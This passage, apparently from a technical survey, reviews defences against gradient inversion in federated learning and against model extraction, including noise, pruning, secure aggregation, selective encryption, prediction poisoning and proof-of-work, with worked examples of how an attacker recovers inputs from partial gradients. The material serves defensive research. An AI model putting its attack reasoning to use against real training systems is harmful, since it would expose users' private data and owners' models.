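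Suppose the attacker has narrowed a private record down to two equally likely candidates, and $\delta$ is zero. With a budget of 0.1, seeing the noisy gradient can raise the attacker's confidence in one candidate from 50% to at most 52.5%. With a budget of 1 the limit is 73%, and with a budget of 10 it is 99.995%. The limit holds for every possible attack, but at a budget of 10 it guarantees almost no protection. Budgets also add up over training, so by the simplest accounting, 100 rounds at 0.1 each use a total budget of 10.

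A small budget requires a lot of noise, which makes the model worse. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (2025) says the loss of performance is usually substantial. In tests on language models, *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) found a significant loss even with little noise and impractically large budgets. Noise weakened the attack in that study but didn't stop it, even at levels that made the model lose most of its usefulness. This is consistent with the theorem, because the budgets were too large to rule out such attacks.

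Noise looks better in some image experiments. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) compares defences against five attacks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make a network easier to attack. An undefended gradient could reveal the training images completely, while noise at a scale of 0.004 made the reconstructions less similar to the originals. Attacks outside these five might do better against the noise.

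Clients can also quantise their gradients, sending each entry with fewer bits. This saves bandwidth and makes the gradient less accurate, but ordinary rounding doesn't guarantee privacy the way differential privacy does.

### Pruning the gradient

A client that prunes its gradient sets the smallest entries to zero and sends only the largest. The attacker can see which entries survived, and matches those:

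$$\min_{x'}\ D\big(s \odot g,\ s \odot h(x')\big)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for each entry that the attacker can see and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

If the client prunes the gradient (6, 2) to (6, 0), more inputs can match the remaining entry. For the model with weights (1, 2) and a correct answer of 3, the input (4, 0.25) gives an output of 4.5 and an error of 1.5, so the first entry of its gradient is 1.5 times 4, which is also 6.

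In a real network, pruning may leave far more equations than unknowns. Removing 90% of a ResNet-18's gradient still leaves about 1.1 million entries, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* reports that pruning at this level made reconstructions less similar to the originals. However, the remaining entries may still determine the image.

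Accuracy falls as clients prune more of the gradient. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* measured a language model's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.72 when clients pruned 75% of the gradient, 0.67 at 90%, 0.61 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%.

Subtler defences, including Soteria, ATS and PRECODE, alter a gradient or the data behind it, but Gu and colleagues note that researchers later found all three unreliable in some cases.

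### Hiding one client among many

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In the common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three clients have gradients of 3, 5 and 4. The first and second share the number 10, the first and third share −7, and the second and third share 2. The clients send:

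- 3 + 10 − 7 = 6
- 5 − 10 + 2 = −3
- 4 + 7 − 2 = 9

The three messages add up to 12, the true sum, because each secret number is added once and subtracted once. In practice, the clients do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so that each message looks completely random by itself.

The attacker now has to match the sum with guesses for every client's data at once:

$$\min_{x'_1, \dots, x'_N}\ D\Big(\sum_i g_i,\ \sum_{j=1}^{N} h(x'_j)\Big)$$

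If 100 clients each compute one gradient on 32 images, attacking the sum of those gradients is like attacking a batch of 3,200 images. Even an attacker who recovered an image couldn't tell from the sum alone which client it came from.

The cryptographic guarantee covers only the individual updates. It doesn't limit what the sum reveals, and some attacks still recover images from large batches. The guarantee also depends on the other clients keeping their gradients from the server. If the second and third clients share theirs, the server can subtract 5 and 4 from 12 to get the first client's 3.

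Secure aggregation doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it makes training more fragile. If the third client's phone loses its connection, the other two messages add up to 3 instead of 8, because some of the secret numbers no longer cancel. The protocol then needs extra steps to repair the sum.

Secure aggregation also combines well with noise. The server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, which includes all their noise, so with 100 clients, each can add noise a tenth as strong as it would need alone. This works only if the other clients add their noise too.

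### Encrypting the gradient

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates that it can't read. If the clients encrypt everything and keep the key to themselves, the server has no gradient to match. The model's accuracy doesn't suffer, and clients that drop out cause little trouble. But Gu and colleagues cite estimates that full encryption increases communication by a factor of 10 to 100 and computation by similar factors, which is too much for many phones.

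Selective encryption has less overhead than full encryption because the client encrypts only the entries that seem most revealing. The attacker's objective is the same as with pruning, except that $s$ now marks the unencrypted entries. Unlike pruned entries, encrypted entries still count in the server's sum, so they still contribute to training.

In their 2025 evaluation, Gu and colleagues compared four criteria for choosing which gradient entries to encrypt: how strongly the entry depends on the input, the entry's size, the size of the matching parameter, and the product of the two sizes. The table gives the smallest share of the gradient that the client had to encrypt to keep LPIPS at or above 0.3 for recovered images, or ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, at or below 0.2 for recovered text. CoLA and SST-2 are collections of short texts.

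| Attack and target | Dependence on input | Entry × parameter | Entry size | Parameter size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' attack, LeNet | 30% | 20% | 20% | Not reached |
| Same attack, larger convolutional network | 30% | 30% | 20% | Not reached |
| LAMP, BERT, CoLA | Not reached | 60% | 40% | Not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, CoLA | Not reached | 50% | 10% | Not reached |
| LAMP, GPT-2, SST-2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | Not reached |
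| DAGER, GPT-2, CoLA | 0.5% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| DAGER, GPT-2, SST-2 | 0.2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |

Encrypting the largest gradient entries works best against the two attacks that search, and it requires no extra computation. This result casts doubt on ordinary pruning, which hides the small entries and sends the large ones. Measuring how much the entries depend on the input took nearly an hour for BERT, even with an approximation, while multiplying the entries by the parameters took a tenth of a second.

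A defence that stops one attack may not stop another. DAGER recovers nothing if the client encrypts GPT-2's attention layers, which are about 23% of its parameters. LAMP still scored 0.71 on ROUGE-1 against the same defence, far above the threshold of 0.2.

Gu and colleagues overstate their theory when they say it provides formal guarantees. Their bound assumes that the attacker's values for the encrypted entries are wrong, but the attacker may be able to calculate the correct values from the unencrypted entries. Suppose the model with weights (1, 2) also has a bias of zero, so the full gradient is 6 and 2 for the weights and 2 for the bias. The client encrypts the largest entry, the 6. An attacker who knows the model and the correct answer of 3 divides the remaining weight entry by the bias entry and gets the second input value, 1. The bias entry also gives the error, 2, so the output is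 3 + 2 = 5 and the first input value must be 5 − 2·1 = 3.

The experiments used only ten images and five to ten texts per dataset, and the results varied a lot between examples. Every gradient came from a single example, which is the easiest case for the attacker, so clients with larger batches might be able to encrypt less.

### Predictions that mislead the copy

Giving customers less detailed answers does little to stop them from training a copy of a service's model. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) found that returning only the most likely label often lowered the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the loss reached up to 23.4 points on CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

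Their own defence, MAD (short for "maximizing angular deviation"), alters the probabilities instead. Each answer gives the copy a parameter gradient to follow, and the defender chooses the answer whose gradient points as far as possible from the true one. If $y$ is the list of true probabilities and $\tilde y$ the altered list, the defender solves

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\| \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\|G^\top \tilde y\|_2} - \frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|_2} \right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - y\| \le \epsilon$$

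Row $k$ of $G$ is the gradient of the copy's log-probability for class $k$, so $G^\top y$ is the direction in which the true answer would move the copy's parameters. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the altered answer useful to customers, and $\tilde y$ must still be a list of probabilities. The quantity in the formula is twice the cosine distance. The defender maximises this distance, which the attacker minimises in gradient inversion.

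MAD solves this with a shortcut. It tries the answers that assign 100% probability to a single class, picks the one whose gradient deviates most, and mixes it with the true answer until the mixture reaches the limit.

Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, replace the angle with an inner product, which makes the problem linear:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \langle G^\top \tilde y,\ z\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - y\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

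They call this gradient redirection, because the defender can choose any target direction $z$. If $z$ points opposite to the true gradient, the defender minimises the inner product between the true and altered gradients. The algorithm goes like this:

1. Score each class by how far its row of $G$ points along $z$.
2. Sort the classes by score.
3. Move a total probability of $\epsilon/2$ from the lowest-scoring classes to the highest-scoring one, emptying the lowest first.

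For example, suppose the copy has two parameters and gives three classes equal probability. The rows of $G$ are (2, 0) for class A, (−1, 1) for class B and (−1, −1) for class C. The limit $\epsilon$ on the sum of the absolute changes is 0.6.

| Answer | Probabilities of A, B, C | Copy's update direction | Inner product with the true direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0° |
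| MAD | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.12 | 59° |
| Redirection | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.10 | 149° |

Redirection reverses the copy's update, while MAD only turns it aside. Mazeika and colleagues also found that redirection did better than MAD by both measures, even though it doesn't optimise the angle. The example shows the cost as well. An honest customer who asks for the most likely class now gets C, when the target's real answer was A. (MAD has a variant that always preserves the top label.)

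Mazeika and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best possible answer, in time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ classes. It also avoids computing all of $G$, which would take one backward pass per class. On CUB200, their defence took 0.42 seconds per query, compared with 2.66 for MAD.

The proof covers only one answer at a time and assumes that the defender knows the copy's network. A real defender has to use a stand-in, called a surrogate, and hope that answers that mislead the surrogate also mislead the copy. There is no theorem about how accurate the copy will be after training.

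### How well does poisoning work?

Orekondy and colleagues tested MAD on six target models against four attacks with 50,000 queries each. The defence reduced the copy's accuracy by 30 to 53% on MNIST and 13 to 28% on CUB200, while the target's own accuracy fell by 1 to 2%.

Mazeika and colleagues' full defence, GRAD², sets every entry of $z$ to 1, which always pushes the copy's parameters in the same direction. This worked substantially better than minimising the inner product, which makes each answer oppose its own true gradient, so the answers can push the copy in different directions and cancel out over many examples.

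The next table gives the copy's error rate when each defence lowers the target's accuracy by one percentage point. The attacker had images similar to the target's training data. Adaptive misinformation, from *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019), gives misleading answers mainly to queries that look unusual.

| Target's data | No defence | Random changes | Adaptive misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
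|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.0% | 9.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.5% | 38.5% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| CUB200 | 40.3% | 48.5% | 53.8% | 49.6% | 54.1% |

GRAD² does best in all three rows, but the attacker still gets a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83.6% accuracy. On CUB200, random changes, which use no gradients, achieve more than half of GRAD²'s effect.

The comparison also gives GRAD² an advantage. The defender had all of the attacker's queries before answering any, and trained GRAD²'s surrogate on them, while MAD used an untrained surrogate. A real service gets queries one by one and doesn't know which customers are attackers.

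The main weakness of poisoning every answer is that the changes have to stay mild enough for honest customers, which limits the protection, as *D-ADD* (2025) points out. When Mazeika and colleagues allowed a total change of 0.1 in the probabilities, the copy's error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 9.0% to 9.5%. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports an attack that can evade both prediction poisoning and adaptive misinformation.

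*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) states the same objective for services that return a list of features instead of class probabilities. Redirection could also mark a stolen copy. In tests where the defender knew the copy's parameters, Mazeika and colleagues steered the copy towards a chosen answer on a secret image. The original model's owner could later use that image to recognise the copy.

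### Making each query cost more

A service can also leave its answers unchanged but require more computation to get them. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets each answer, by finding a string whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, starts with a certain number of zero bits. Ten zeros take about 1,000 tries on average, and twenty take about a million.

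The puzzles get harder as a customer's queries reveal more, which the service estimates with a measure borrowed from differential privacy. By this measure, attackers' queries revealed information up to seven times faster than ordinary ones. Dziedzic and colleagues report up to 100 times more computation for attackers and up to twice as much for ordinary customers. This should especially slow attacks that estimate gradients from millions of outputs. Copying is still possible, and an attacker whose queries look ordinary would presumably need much less computation.

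### Protecting the server's half in split learning

In split learning, the server can't withhold gradients, because the clients need them to train. Li and colleagues instead tried to make the client's half of the model less useful to an attacker. They used L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the client's weights, to limit how well those layers can extract features.

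The table shows the results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with five layers on the server:

| Strength of the penalty | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| 0.00005 | 90.4% | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.0001 | 88.4% | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| 0.0002 | 85.0% | 76.5% | 80.8% |

The strongest penalty lowered the copy's accuracy by about 14 percentage points and the target's by about 7. With four layers on the server, the copy's accuracy fell by 10.5 points and the target's by 8.5, which is a poor trade-off. The mildest penalty had a useful side effect with five server layers, where it more than doubled the server's error in reconstructing the clients' images.

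All these figures come from the attack that trains on 1,000 real examples and uses no gradients. The penalty's effect on gradient matching is an open question, and the penalty offers no guarantee against any attack.

### Withholding or blurring explanations

A company that explains its decisions with saliency maps can stop gradient queries by withholding the maps. An attacker then has no access to the exact gradient but can still estimate it from the model's outputs, using many more queries.

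The provider could also publish coarser saliency maps, for example by smoothing them, dropping the signs or showing only the most important pixels. But smoothing with SmoothGrad made practically no difference in Milli and colleagues' experiments, and there is no proof that coarser maps protect the model.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that withholding explanations and confidence scores harms honest users and makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinise a model, effects that accuracy figures don't measure. Their two examples are from 2022, when OpenAI's service returned about 2% of the available probabilities and AI21 Studio's returned about 0.03%.
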